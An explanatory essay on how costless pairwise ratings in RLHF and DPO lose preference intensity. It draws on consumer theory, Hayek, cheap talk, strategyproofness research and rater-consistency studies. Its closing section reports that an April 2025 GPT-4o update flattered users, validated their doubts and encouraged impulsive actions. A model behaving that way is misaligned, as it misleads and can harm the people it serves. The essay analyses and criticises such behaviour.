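# Costless ratings and the loss of preference intensity in AI feedback

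## Preference labels and what intensity means

Preference intensity is how much someone prefers one option to another, not which one they prefer or how sure they are. A shopper with a limited budget reveals something about it when she gives up one thing to get another. Developers of AI chat systems collect large numbers of preferences to train their systems, but mostly in a form that leaves intensity out. A rater (a paid annotator, an ordinary user, or a second AI model standing in for one) looks at two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The rater gives up nothing to make the pick, and it looks the same in the data whether the worse answer had a misplaced comma or a dangerous medical error.

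### From a choice to a trained system

A language model first learns to predict text. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant that answers questions, writes code and declines some requests. They can check some of the results, such as whether a mathematical answer matches the known one or a program passes its tests. They use preference labels for results that can't be checked this way. In *Lecture 8* of his course on post-training, Nathan Lambert gives the example of two models' poems about an optimistic goldfish. There is no correct poem, but people can say which of the two they like better, and can do so far more easily than they could write a good poem themselves.

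To make a label by pairwise comparison, developers get two responses to a prompt from one or two models, and a rater marks one as better. The training set stores the prompt, both responses and a single bit for the choice.

Developers then use the comparisons in one of two ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a separate reward model that gives any response a single score. They adjust it until the chosen responses tend to score above the rejected ones, usually using the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that relates the probability of choosing one response over another to the difference between their scores. The system under training then writes new responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses no reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen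 response relative to the rejected one, comparing both probabilities with those from a frozen copy of the original system.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, write out what RLHF tries to maximize. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the system gives response y to prompt x, and let r(x, y) be the reward model's score for that response. Among the systems that stay close enough to the starting point, training looks for the one with the largest value of

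Σₓ Σᵧ π(y|x) · r(x, y)

which is the expected score of the system's response to each prompt, added up over all prompts. Adding scores across prompts only makes sense if their sizes mean something. In this sum a gain of 5 points on one prompt outweighs losses of 1 point on four others. But nobody asked the raters about points. They gave one bit per pair, and the sizes come out of the fitting.

### How developers collect the labels

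Lambert shows several interfaces for collecting feedback. In Anthropic's early research tool, raters reviewed a whole conversation and then marked their preference on an eight-point scale with no midpoint. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two completions side by side. Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare models, has a button for a tie, and some products offer only a thumbs up or down. On scales with several points, raters can record how much better a response is, but according to Lambert almost everyone reduces the answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

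Lambert puts a typical contract with a vendor of human labels at about $500,000, and says buyers throw away much of the first batches while they work out what they want. In *Lecture 7* of the same course, he estimates that a human preference label costs $1 to $10 or more, and one from a model less than a cent. Model labels became the default after some early debate over whether they worked well. He passes on a rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while model labels are consistent but carry biases that training builds into the system. The leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage, and no study has established the right mix of human and model labels across all domains.

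In practice, developers mix the two kinds. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), on one of NVIDIA's open models, describes an RLHF dataset that combines HelpSteer3 (human labels published by NVIDIA), some of the votes from Chatbot Arena, and synthetic safety examples. The developers trained a judge model with the HelpSteer3 method, then used it to compare every pair of responses that the system wrote to a given prompt. The judge's many choices therefore depend on a set of human ones.

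In some preference pairs, nobody judges the responses. The developers of *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, deliberately paired responses with a clear gap in capability. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that in 125,000 of the DPO pairs, the chosen response comes from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model with 0.6 billion. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs, and 10,000 more come from multi-turn conversations. In the pairs based on model size, "chosen" means only that the larger model wrote the response.

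There seems to be no public figure for how much of the industry's post-training still depends on preference labels. NVIDIA's unusually detailed reports on its Nemotron models suggest a minority share. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) treats reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, where a program or a known answer determines the score, as the primary stage, and adds RLHF later to improve instruction-following, robustness and the quality of interaction. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA trained more than ten specialist models as teachers for the final one. RLHF is the main method for the chat teacher and a supplement for the teacher of instruction-following and factuality, while most of the others learn from tests, checkers or worked examples. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the teacher trained mainly by RLHF guided the final model on 20% of prompts in one round of this teaching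 and on 30% in the next.

These are shares of prompts for a single model, and they do not measure computing power or influence on behaviour. Preference judgements also enter at other points in training. For example, NVIDIA had a judge model pick the best of several candidate responses to build the chat examples for Nemotron 3 Ultra's supervised training. So preference labels probably now make up a small part of training by volume, at least for models trained this way, but still play a major role in tone, helpfulness and other qualities that no test can check.

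### Direction, intensity, confidence and agreement

Ordinal data give only the order of options, while cardinal data also give meaning to the size of the differences, so that one gap can be five times another. In a marathon, the placings are ordinal because they are the same whether the winner led by a second or by ten minutes, and the finishing times are cardinal because they record that lead. A pairwise comparison is the simplest ordinal data, since it records only which of two options is preferred. Ratings on a five-point scale are written as numbers but are not cardinal. As Whitfill and Slocum point out, a response rated 1 out of 5 is not in any meaningful sense five times less good than a response rated 5 out of 5.

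Four properties of preferences are easy to confuse. Direction is which option the rater prefers. Intensity is how much she prefers it, which *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) defines as the difference between the two options' utilities, or the values she places on them. Confidence is how sure she is of the direction. Agreement, which is a property of a group, is how often different raters choose the same option.

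Suppose two answers give a traveller the same train and platform, but one misspells "platform" as "platfrom". Nearly every rater would confidently prefer the correctly spelled answer and would choose it again next week, but hardly anyone would pay even a cent for the correction. Whitfill and Slocum compare this kind of typo with dangerously wrong medical advice. Raters would reject an answer with either fault nearly every time, so their choices alone make the two faults look equally important.

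Raters can also split evenly over a choice that matters a great deal to them. Suppose they compare two answers about whether a patient may combine two medicines, and one answer is right while the other is harmful. Raters without medical training may have to guess, and may split evenly, though each of them would care a great deal about getting the right answer. Or suppose half of a group strongly wants a formal tone and the other half strongly wants a casual one. Agreement is then as low as it can be, even though every preference is intense.

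Measured agreement depends a good deal on who does the rating. In *TaP* (2025), a study of automatically generated preference data, human annotators agreed with one another on close to 80% of 300 sampled pairs, while language models agreed with one another on more than 90%. The models may have agreed more because they share habits of judgement, so their higher agreement is not good evidence that their preferences were stronger.

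Confidence scales have a different weakness, which is that they can mix how certain a rater is with how large the difference is. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), human annotators and a model judge decided which of two stories was more similar to a reference story and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Confidence predicted agreement. When the model gave a 5, it agreed with the humans in 94.6% of cases where they gave a 4 and 97.0% where they gave a 5. When the model gave a 2 or a 3, agreement was essentially random, however sure the humans were. But the lowest point on the scale meant that the two stories were equally similar to the reference, so a rater could be quite certain of that judgment and still have to give the lowest confidence rating.

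Some evidence suggests that stronger preferences are also steadier. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) compared answers to their own past ChatGPT queries and marked one as much better or slightly better, or both as about the same. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 34 of the 46 pairs they had first marked "much better" (73.9%) and in 17 of the 29 they had marked "slightly better" (58.6%). The samples are small, and the gap between the two rates is only about 1.4 standard errors, so chance could have produced it. A move from "slightly better" to "about the same" also counted as a failure to repeat, even though it is a single step on the scale.

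Preference intensity is probably loosely related to agreement among raters, and may be related in the same way to how long a rater takes to answer. Kaufmann and colleagues use agreement and response time as proxies for intensity, but warn that both are often noisy and also depend on other things, such as how fast an individual rater works.

### When the size of a preference changes the decision

Knowing which response is preferred would be enough if a system only had to choose between two responses to one prompt, the results were certain, and the choice affected nothing else. Often, at least one of these conditions does not hold.

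Training rarely improves every answer at once, because developers keep the system close to its starting point and its weights have limited capacity. An update that helps on one prompt may therefore hurt on another. For example, an update might correct a wrong dosage in one answer and make two poems slightly duller. It would lose two to one on a count of pairwise wins, but no sensible developer would reject it.

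Risk raises the same difficulty within a single decision. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a system that must choose between a risky action, usually good and occasionally catastrophic, and a safe one with middling results. Suppose the good outcome is worth 10, the middling one 8 and the catastrophe 0, and the risky action goes well 19 times in 20. Its expected value is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 = 9.5, which beats 8. If the catastrophe is instead worth −90, the expected value drops to 9.5 − 4.5 = 5, and the safe action is better. The order of the three outcomes is the same in both cases, so if raters always pick the option they value more, no number of pairwise comparisons among these outcomes could distinguish the two.

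A smaller benefit of intensity is that it lets a reward model learn more from each label. If a rater strongly prefers A to C but only weakly prefers A to B, she must prefer B to C, so there is no need to ask her to compare those two.

The raters are not at fault for this. Someone who marks a corrected spelling and a corrected dosage with the same click has answered truthfully both times, and had no way, and little reason, to add that the dosage mattered far more. What does a label leave out when raters give up nothing to provide it, and can developers recover the missing information by asking raters for something else or by interpreting existing labels better?

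## How a budget makes buyers reveal how much they care

Economists' standard account of how spending reveals preferences begins with a shopper who can't afford everything she wants. Levin and Milgrom (2004), in *Consumer Theory*, write her problem as

maximize u(x) subject to p · x ≤ w

Here x lists how much of each good she buys, p lists the prices, and w is her budget. Her utility, u(x), is a number that is higher for combinations she likes better. The constraint is that she can't spend more than her budget.

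### Where the last dollar goes

Suppose she has roughly divided her budget between tea and books and considers moving one dollar from tea to books. She would lose the benefit of her last dollar of tea and gain the benefit of one more dollar of books. If the gain is larger, she should move the dollar and then consider moving another. Each extra dollar of books usually adds less than the one before, while each dollar taken from tea is a bigger loss, so at some point a dollar benefits her equally in either place and she stops.

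The utility from one more unit of a good is its marginal utility (MU). Dividing it by the price gives the utility from one more dollar spent on that good. At the best division of the budget, this figure is the same for every good she buys:

MU₁ / p₁ = MU₂ / p₂ = … = λ

Levin and Milgrom reach the same condition with calculus. They add the term λ(w − p · x) to utility, which puts a charge of λ on each dollar she spends, and set the derivative for each good k to zero. The result is MUₖ = λpₖ, where λ is the utility of one extra dollar of budget. For a good she doesn't buy, they get only an inequality, which means that even the first unit would give her no more utility per dollar than the goods she already buys.

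An observer can't see a buyer's marginal utilities but can infer their ratio from prices. If she buys some of each of two goods and spends her budget to get the most utility, the ratio of their marginal utilities equals the ratio of their prices. For example, if a book costs four times as much as a box of tea and she buys some of each, one more book is worth about four more boxes of tea to her. Her purchases therefore reveal the intensity of her preference, measured in tea, without anyone asking her for a rating.

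As an example, let her utility be 3 ln x + ln y and her budget 100. The natural logarithm, ln, keeps rising but ever more slowly, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. The marginal utilities are 3/x and 1/y, and the condition becomes

3/x = λpₓ and 1/y = λpᵧ

She therefore spends pₓx = 3/λ on the first good and pᵧy = 1/λ on the second. The two amounts must add up to 100, so 4/λ = 100 and λ = 0.04. She spends 75 on x and 25 on y, whatever the prices are. If both goods cost 1 per unit, she buys 75 units and 25 units, and the last unit of either adds about 0.04 to her utility.

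A second buyer has the same budget and utility 1.1 ln x + ln y. He spends about 52 on x and 48 on y. If each buyer had ten units of both goods and could choose one more unit of either, both would choose x, and a pairwise comparison would record the same bit for both. But their spending shows that she cares about x, relative to y, far more than he does. At equal prices, both stop where one more unit of x is worth the same to them as one more unit of y, so the difference in their tastes appears in how much x each buys before that point.

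### Displacement and consequences

A budget reveals how much buyers care because buying more of one good leaves less money for others. If two goods were free, buyers would take as much of each as they could use, and the amounts would not show how much of one they would give up for the other. Buyers also have a reason to choose carefully, because they live with the result. Someone who fills in a hypothetical shopping list with imaginary money must still stay within the budget but loses nothing by choosing carelessly, which is a known concern about willingness-to-pay surveys.

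The economists who built revealed preference theory were trying to infer preferences from purchases, not measure feelings. In *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938), Samuelson described a field that had dropped one assumption after another, including that utility can be measured cardinally. Ten years later, in *Consumption Theory in Terms of Revealed Preference*, Samuelson explained that an observer can infer which of two batches of goods a consumer prefers by comparing what they cost at different prices. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, state that a buyer who chooses one bundle when she could also afford another reveals that she prefers the first. Samuelson's weak axiom adds that she should not reveal the opposite preference on another occasion.

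The buyer in the example passes this test. When x and y each cost 1, she buys 75 units of x and 25 of y. When the price of x triples, she buys 25 of each. The second bundle would have cost only 50 at the old prices, so her original choice reveals that she prefers the first bundle. At the new prices the first bundle would cost 250, which is more than she has, so her switch is consistent with that preference.

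Each purchase is thus an ordinal choice, like a pairwise label, but it carries more information because the buyer rejected every other bundle she could have bought for 100. When she chose 75 and 25, she turned down close alternatives such as 74 and 26 or 76 and 24, and those rejections show the rate at which she would trade one good for the other. A rater who compares two answers to one prompt never has to give up a little of one thing to get a little more of another.

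A theorem of Sydney Afriat's from 1967, which Demuynck and Hjertstrand present, shows how far a finite record of purchases can be taken. Suppose the record contains no contradictions, even through chains of comparisons. Then for each purchase t it is possible to find a utility number Uᵗ and a positive number λᵗ such that, for every other purchase s,

Uˢ − Uᵗ ≤ λᵗ pᵗ · (xˢ − xᵗ)

Switching from the bundle she chose to another would increase the buyer's utility by at most the other bundle's extra cost multiplied by the utility of an extra dollar.

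These utility numbers are not unique, however. If we multiply the buyer's utility function by ten, λ also becomes ten times as large, and she buys the same things. In a more extreme example, Levin and Milgrom subtract a constant from the utility function and cube the result. The preferences stay the same, but the marginal utility of wealth at one point drops from a positive number to zero. A budget therefore measures how much of one thing a person will give up for another, not an amount of satisfaction. A developer needs to know the same thing when improving one answer makes another worse.

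### Prices and scattered knowledge

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, asked how a society can make good use of facts that no single person knows, including how important people's various ends are to them. In his example, a new use for tin appears somewhere, or a source of supply disappears. Users of tin economize because the price rises, and they don't need to know which of these happened. A manufacturer who can easily switch to another metal will presumably do so early, while one with no good substitute pays the higher price. Neither has to explain his needs to a planner.

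Hayek described an index of value as a single number that condenses a resource's significance. He thought a central authority working from statistics would lose much of the knowledge behind that number, because statisticians have to lump together items that differ in place, quality and other particulars. A developer with a large table of pairwise labels has a similar problem, since only the raters know how much they cared about each choice.

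Hayek did not claim that prices do this perfectly, and he noted that they do it less well as they become more rigid. Two other limits would remain even if every price adjusted instantly.

### Marginal value and total value

A price shows what the last unit is worth to a buyer, which can be very different from what the whole supply is worth. Suppose a hiker would pay 50 for a first litre of water, 10 for a second, 2 for a third and 0.50 for a fourth, and water costs 0.50 a litre. She buys four litres, paying 2 for water that is worth 62.50 to her. Her spending doesn't include the difference of 60.50, which is her consumer's surplus, so someone who judged by spending alone would conclude that she cares more about a bottle of wine than about water.

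Marginal values are the right ones for a developer deciding where to make the next small improvement, but they are a poor guide to larger changes. If a system already gets nearly every dosage right, its users might pay little for more accuracy but a great deal to avoid losing the accuracy they have.

Actual buyers also usually have to purchase whole units, but Levin and Milgrom's model lets the buyer purchase any fraction of a unit, which makes the marginal condition exact. Someone who pays $20 for a month of access to an AI system reveals only that the month is worth at least $20 to her. It could be worth $21 or $2,000, and the payment doesn't show which of several hundred answers made it worthwhile.

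### Two buyers with the same tastes

The other limit concerns comparisons between people. Let two buyers both have the utility function 3 ln x + ln y, with budgets of 100 and 1,000, and let both goods cost 1. Then offer each of them an improvement to some service that would add 0.1 to the utility of either. When a buyer divides her budget in the best way, her utility is 4 ln w plus a constant, so the largest amount b that she would pay solves

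4 ln(w − b) + 0.1 = 4 ln w

which gives b = w(1 − e^(−0.025)), or about 2.5% of her budget.

| | Budget of 100 | Budget of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on x | 75 | 750 |
| Spending on y | 25 | 250 |
| Utility of one more dollar | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| Highest bid for the improvement | 2.47 | 24.69 |

The richer buyer bids ten times as much, although both have the same tastes and would get the same benefit. Even if the improvement added 0.5 to the poorer buyer's utility, five times as much as to the richer buyer's, she would bid only 11.75 and lose the auction.

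Purchases can't justify correcting for this by giving more weight to a poor person's dollars, because they can't confirm that a unit of utility means the same thing for both buyers, as the example assumed. If we multiplied the richer buyer's utility function by ten, she would buy the same things, but her last dollar would add 0.04, just like the poorer buyer's. Levin and Milgrom point out that utilitarians once hoped to use the marginal utility of income to guide redistribution, and that nothing in the theory as they develop it supports doing so. An old textbook, *Political economy*, accepts that money matters less to a person as she gets richer, other things being equal, but concludes that the surpluses of different consumers are too different to be added together.

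Irving Fisher tried to get around the problem in *A Statistical Method for Measuring "Marginal Utility"*, published in *Economic Essays in Honor of John Bates Clark*. He imagined families with identical tastes but different incomes and prices. He also assumed that a family's desire for one more unit of food depends only on how much food it already has, and not on its housing or its neighbours' circumstances. Two families with the same ration then want the next unit equally, and dividing that want by the local price of food gives the value of a dollar to each family. This comparison between families relies on the assumption that their wants are equally strong when their rations are equal. Bids alone are therefore not comparable measures of welfare, and any correction requires a moral or psychological judgement that the market doesn't supply.

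### Bargaining by AI agents

*Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, by Seb Krier, proposes extending prices to many matters that people now settle by rules or politics. It starts from Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and a neighbour could reach a private deal if the costs of bargaining were low enough. Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind and writes in a personal capacity, thinks AI agents could bring those costs down. Each person would have an agent that learns what she wants and bargains for her.

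In one example, a parent of a child with asthma has an agent that posts a high price for diesel trucks entering the street. A delivery company's agent compares this "clean air fee" with the cost of a detour and picks the cheaper option. If a neighbour is in labour and needs to reach the hospital, the agents drop the price to clear a path for her. A flat ban on emissions would not distinguish trivial harms from intolerable ones, or frivolous trips from essential ones. The complaint about pairwise labels is very similar, because they record which response a rater prefers but not how strongly.

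Krier suggests using willingness to pay to decide commercial matters, such as delivery routes, and equal votes to decide community values, such as neighbourhood character. Equal votes remove the advantage of wealth, but they also discard intensity, since a resident who barely cares counts as much as one who would have to move away. The essay doesn't apply this division very strictly. In an example a few paragraphs later, a developer pays every homeowner to consent to an ugly building, which puts a price on neighbourhood character.

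That example also shows how hard it is to get honest prices. To stop one owner from holding out for a very high payment, Krier has the owners privately enter the lowest payment they would accept, and software combines the entries into a single offer. He argues that nobody gains by exaggerating, because all owners receive the same price and an inflated figure only makes the deal more likely to fail. This seems right for an owner whose figure doesn't affect the common price. But if the price has to satisfy every owner, the one with the highest minimum sets it, and she can raise her own payment by claiming more, as long as the developer still accepts. Krier also proposes taxing the values people claim, which would put a cost on exaggeration like the one that makes ordinary spending informative.

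Krier concedes that unequal wealth is a problem. A poor farmer may sell pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory because he needs cash. People also tend to demand more to give up a right than they would pay to acquire it, so the outcome depends heavily on who holds the right at the start. Krier's remedies include vouchers and a basic allowance of computing credits for everyone. An allowance would narrow the gap but not close it. If the two buyers above each received 100 extra, they would have 200 and 1,100, and the richer one would still bid five and a half times as much. Krier also accepts that some dangers, such as an engineered pathogen, should not be bargained over, and leaves them to the state.

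It is also unclear how the agents would learn how much their users care. Krier cites research that compresses people's preference data into short written principles. If those data record only which option someone chose, an agent will have to get the strength of the preference from somewhere else before it can bid. One reader of the essay also commented that some of the friction in bargaining is useful, because the effort of overcoming it signals what people really want. The reader gives the example of job applications, where AI has made it trivial to send customized résumés in bulk. Employers can presumably now infer less about an applicant's interest from a customized résumé.

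### From markets to feedback on AI

AI training needs rates of exchange almost as much as a market does. Hayek observed that even a single mind that knew all the facts would constantly have to use such rates to decide what to give up for what. The developer of a single model is in roughly that position, but takes the rates from the reward model's scores, while market rates come from what buyers have given up.

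A budget would not fix every fault in the labels. Levin and Milgrom's buyer has perfect information about what she is buying, but a rater who can't tell which of two dosages is correct would still be guessing when she spent her money. Choices can also be a poor guide to preferences even when the chooser knows the options. *Aggregation*, a chapter in a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, gives the example of a smart pantry whose owner eats Doritos whenever they are there, although he might prefer to eat something healthier. The chapter also lists fatigue over long sessions and strategic labelling as reasons annotators' choices may not match their preferences.

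Ownership is the hardest part of the comparison to carry over. A shopper buys tea for herself, but a change to a model's weights affects everyone who uses that model. Some features can be private, since a system can be formal with one user and casual with another, but a general improvement in medical accuracy is shared. Samuelson analysed shared goods in *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* (1954) and concluded, as the blog post *Chicago is not so much a place as a state of mind* (2017) recounts, that no decentralized price system can determine the best level of such goods, because each person gains by pretending to want them less than she does.

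Suppose an improvement to a shared model costs 90 and is worth 50, 40 and 30 to its three users. The total value is 120, so the improvement is worth making. But if the developer charges each user whatever she says it is worth to her, the first may say 20 and hope that the others will cover the rest. If all three understate in this way, the developer collects too little and drops the improvement. If the developer asks without charging, users are tempted to overstate instead, and the first may as well say 500. Giving participants an equal allowance of voice credits, which they can spend only on votes, would at least remove the temptation to save money by understating.

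People also have preferences about answers they will never read. *Aggregation* calls these "nosy" preferences, and its examples include not wanting other people to see instructions for building a bomb. Someone may care about this far more than about anything in her own conversations, yet her spending on her own use of the system would barely reflect it.

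## What a rating that costs nothing records

A rating is costless only in the sense that a rater gives up nothing by choosing one label over another. Labelling still takes time, and developers pay for much of it, but she has to read both answers whichever one she picks, and she usually earns the same either way. Marking an answer "much better" instead of "slightly better" doesn't limit what she can say about the next pair, and she could mark every pair in the batch "much better". A shopper on a budget, by contrast, has to buy less tea if she wants more books.

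Some raters do stand to lose something depending on the labels they choose. Coyne (2026) reports in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that when OpenAI chose raters for InstructGPT, an early RLHF project from 2022, the researchers tended to turn down candidates who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. An unusual choice could therefore lose a candidate the job. But this penalty depends on how often she disagrees with the researchers, so it encourages her to guess their views but gives her no reason to show how strong her preferences are.

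Rating an answer also takes unpaid users a little effort. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training on "Love Reactions", a heart emoji that users can attach to a response. The developers chose hearts because they were easy to interpret and correlated with longer-term measures such as whether users came back. Most responses never receive a heart, and someone who taps it probably liked the answer more than someone who reads on, so the decision to rate gives a little information about how strongly users felt. But the tap takes the same effort for a good joke as for advice that prevented a serious mistake, and both enter the training data as a 1.

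### Who has a stake in the result

A rater's stake is what she could gain or lose from her own label's effect on the system. It depends on how much one label can change the system and how much she would care about the change.

Paid annotators can have a lot of influence over a system's behavior but little stake in it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues gave contractors a one- or two-sentence description of a task, such as making a simulated robot walk, and had them compare several hundred to several thousand pairs of video clips. A few people largely determined how the robot moved, but the way it moved presumably made no difference to their lives.

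Users are in the opposite position, because they have to live with the system's answers but each has very little influence on it. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week in the spring of 2025, so one thumbs-down could hardly change the shared model. A user has more at stake in her ratings if the system adapts to them, or if she belongs to a group that coordinates its feedback.

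The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* earned $14 an hour comparing answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT themselves. They were well placed to know which answer they wanted, but had almost no stake in the sense used here, because their labels had no effect on the ChatGPT they would use the next day.

A rater with no stake in the outcome has no reason to lie, but little reason to rate carefully. A larger stake gives her a reason to be careful, but also a reason to exaggerate if she thinks other raters or the developer want something different.

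### Cheap talk and exaggeration

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it costs nothing and the listener can't check it. Cheap talk can still be informative when the speaker has no reason to mislead the listener, as when a stranger tells you which platform your train leaves from. But if the speaker and listener want different things, some of the information is lost.

Suppose raters mark one answer as "slightly better" or "much better" than another, and everyone knows that the developer gives "much better" more weight. If each rater wants the final system to suit her own taste, even one with a faint preference does best to say "much better". The developer still learns which answer each rater prefers, but not how strongly she prefers it. If saying "much better" used up part of a limited budget for all her prompts, a rater with a faint preference would have a reason to hold back.

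*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) includes an example that uses a scale from 0 to 10. Two raters give a response a 6, while a third thinks it deserves a 3. If she rates it a 3, the average is 5. If she rates it a 0 instead, she faces no penalty for lying, and the average falls to 4, which is closer to the 3 she wanted.

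The developer could prevent her exaggeration from changing the result by using the median, which is 6 whether she reports a 3 or a 0. Under the median, a rater who only wants to bring the result closer to her true rating never gains by misreporting. But this works only because the median ignores how far below the middle her rating is, so it would also discard the intensity of her preference if she honestly thought the response deserved a 0.

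Honest raters cause a different problem, because nothing makes them use a scale the same way. One rater may say "much better" whenever she catches a factual slip, while another saves it for errors that could hurt someone. They may not even judge the same quality. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each could apply her own meaning consistently, so asking the same people again wouldn't reveal the difference.

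### The case for plain comparisons

A binary comparison leaves raters little room to exaggerate. A rater who detests an answer and one who finds it slightly worse each get one vote against it, and neither can make that vote count for more. If a majority vote decides a single pair and affects nothing else, a rater also gains nothing by lying, because voting for the answer she likes less can only help that answer win. The one-vote limit protects developers who can't tell strong feelings from exaggerated ones.

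Comparisons also spare raters from having to invent a scale. This was the main reason for using them in the 2017 experiments, which trained AI agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games. Christiano and colleagues found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Besides choosing the better of two clips, raters could mark them as equally good or say that they couldn't compare them.

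Contractors also worked quickly, taking three to five seconds over an average pair of clips, and whole experiments needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. The researchers estimated that 5,000 labels would take about five hours, or roughly $36 of labour at the US minimum wage. But each clip lasted only one or two seconds. Speed is a weaker argument for binary labels in chat systems than it was for robots, because someone comparing two long answers about a tax return may need several minutes to read them, and asking her how much better one is would add little to that time.

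Christiano and colleagues also tested perfect scores by replacing the human with a program that knew the true reward for each clip. They trained the reward model either on comparisons or on the rewards themselves. In the robotics tasks, comparisons worked much better. The researchers thought this was because the rewards varied so widely in scale that they were hard to predict. In the Atari games, where they had reduced the rewards to little more than their sign, neither method was consistently better. They warned that this simplification would not suit the robotics tasks, where the relative sizes of the rewards matter for learning. They used comparisons as an easier way to estimate those sizes, by fitting scores to many choices.

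Researchers then applied human feedback to language models. Conitzer and colleagues mention projects from 2019 and 2022 in which people ranked or scored several outputs at once. In the early OpenAI projects that Coyne reviews, raters were mostly meant to judge as the researchers would. For one 2019 project, the researchers supplied about 100 example comparisons. In a 2020 project on summarizing text, the researchers used their own judgement to define a good summary. If all raters are trying to reproduce one team's standard, researchers have less reason to ask how strongly each rater feels.

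Raters still compare two outputs at a time, but the task has changed. For a robot learning a backflip, they compare two attempts at the same goal. A chat system has to handle dosages, poems and tax returns with the same weights, and no rater compares an improvement in a poem with an improvement in dosage advice.

The protection against exaggeration is also limited, because it applies to each pair separately and training draws on all of them. Training infers the strength of a preference partly from how consistently a rater chooses one way, so a rater can exaggerate a preference by choosing that way every time. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analyse raters who give only binary choices but want the final system to serve their own tastes. They prove that with one existing method, a single strategic rater can make the resulting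 system almost arbitrarily bad for the group in the worst case.

In this construction, the rater overstates her preference for a feature that nobody cares about, including her. Suppose no rater minds whether answers use bullet points, but the answers she likes happen to have them. The other raters split evenly on bullet points, so if she always chooses them, the system learns to favour them. It then also favours the answers she wanted.

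Kleine Buening and colleagues show that if a method never rewards any of k raters for misreporting, the system it produces may give the group no more than 1/k of the benefit of the best possible system. Such a method must in effect either follow one fixed rater or choose between two fixed options. As a compromise, they propose estimating each rater's reward function separately and taking the median of the estimates. This nearly removes the incentive to misreport if the developer has enough varied data from each rater and some further assumptions hold.

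These are worst-case results about raters who understand the training method well enough to game it, and they don't measure how many real raters try. Paid annotators probably seldom try, since they have little to gain. The results matter more if developers take feedback from organized groups of users, or invite the public to shape a system that everyone will share.

### How steady the labels are

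Noise is another possible reason for a developer to ignore ratings of strength, but the three-day repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives some evidence that these ratings are not mostly noise. Participants chose the same side again for 73.9% of the pairs they had first marked "much better" and 58.6% of those they had marked "slightly better".

Participants could also answer "about the same", as they did for 18% of pairs in the main dataset. Someone who chose that option 18% of the time and otherwise flipped a coin would pick the original side again in about 41% of cases. After a "much better" choice, participants picked the same side again far more often than that. After a "slightly better" choice, they did so about 18 percentage points more often than chance, with a standard error of about 9 points. The "slightly better" choices therefore probably reflect some real preference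 too, though 29 pairs from ten people are too few to establish it.

The researchers decided that the slight preferences were too unsteady and based their reward model only on the "much better" pairs, which made up 291 of the 673 judgments in which a participant had preferred one answer. A strength label can therefore help a developer decide which judgments to trust, even when raters give up nothing by using it. But nobody in the study had a reason to inflate a rating, so we can't tell from its results whether "much better" would remain the steadier label if participants knew that it gave them more influence over a system they used.

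Some labels may not reflect any preference. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of research into surveys, in which people often answer questions on which they have no opinion. A 1964 study found that some respondents, when asked the same political question again months later, gave essentially random answers. The researchers looked for this in two AI feedback datasets in which people had rated responses or prompts on 100-point scales. In one, an annotator rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock reply, three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100.

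The other dataset contained ratings of how harmful prompts were. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. For prompts that the researchers judged equivalent, 16.7% of the annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points, while 70.8% were within 15 points of each other.

Ghafouri and colleagues selected 44 cases in which the same annotator's ratings of identical content differed by at least 15 points. They classified 57% of these as "non-attitudes", meaning answers with no preference behind them. Because the cases were chosen for their inconsistency, the 57% is not an estimate of how many labels in general have no preference behind them. In the wider sample from the same dataset, about a fifth of the near-identical pairs showed a gap that large.

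The researchers also found that more consistent annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average, and that removing the least consistent ones reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They conclude that inconsistency makes harm ratings more lenient. But part of the effect may come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict herself. A developer who removes inconsistent annotators may therefore also be removing lenient ones. The researchers acknowledge that it is still unknown whether such filtering improves a reward model.

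Because these were numerical ratings, the findings count more heavily against scores than against comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. But if a rater has to choose between two equally bland greetings, she will still produce a label, and it will look the same in the data as her choice between a safe dosage and a dangerous one. If she had a budget, she could spend none of it on the greetings.

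### Thumbs-up data and the GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

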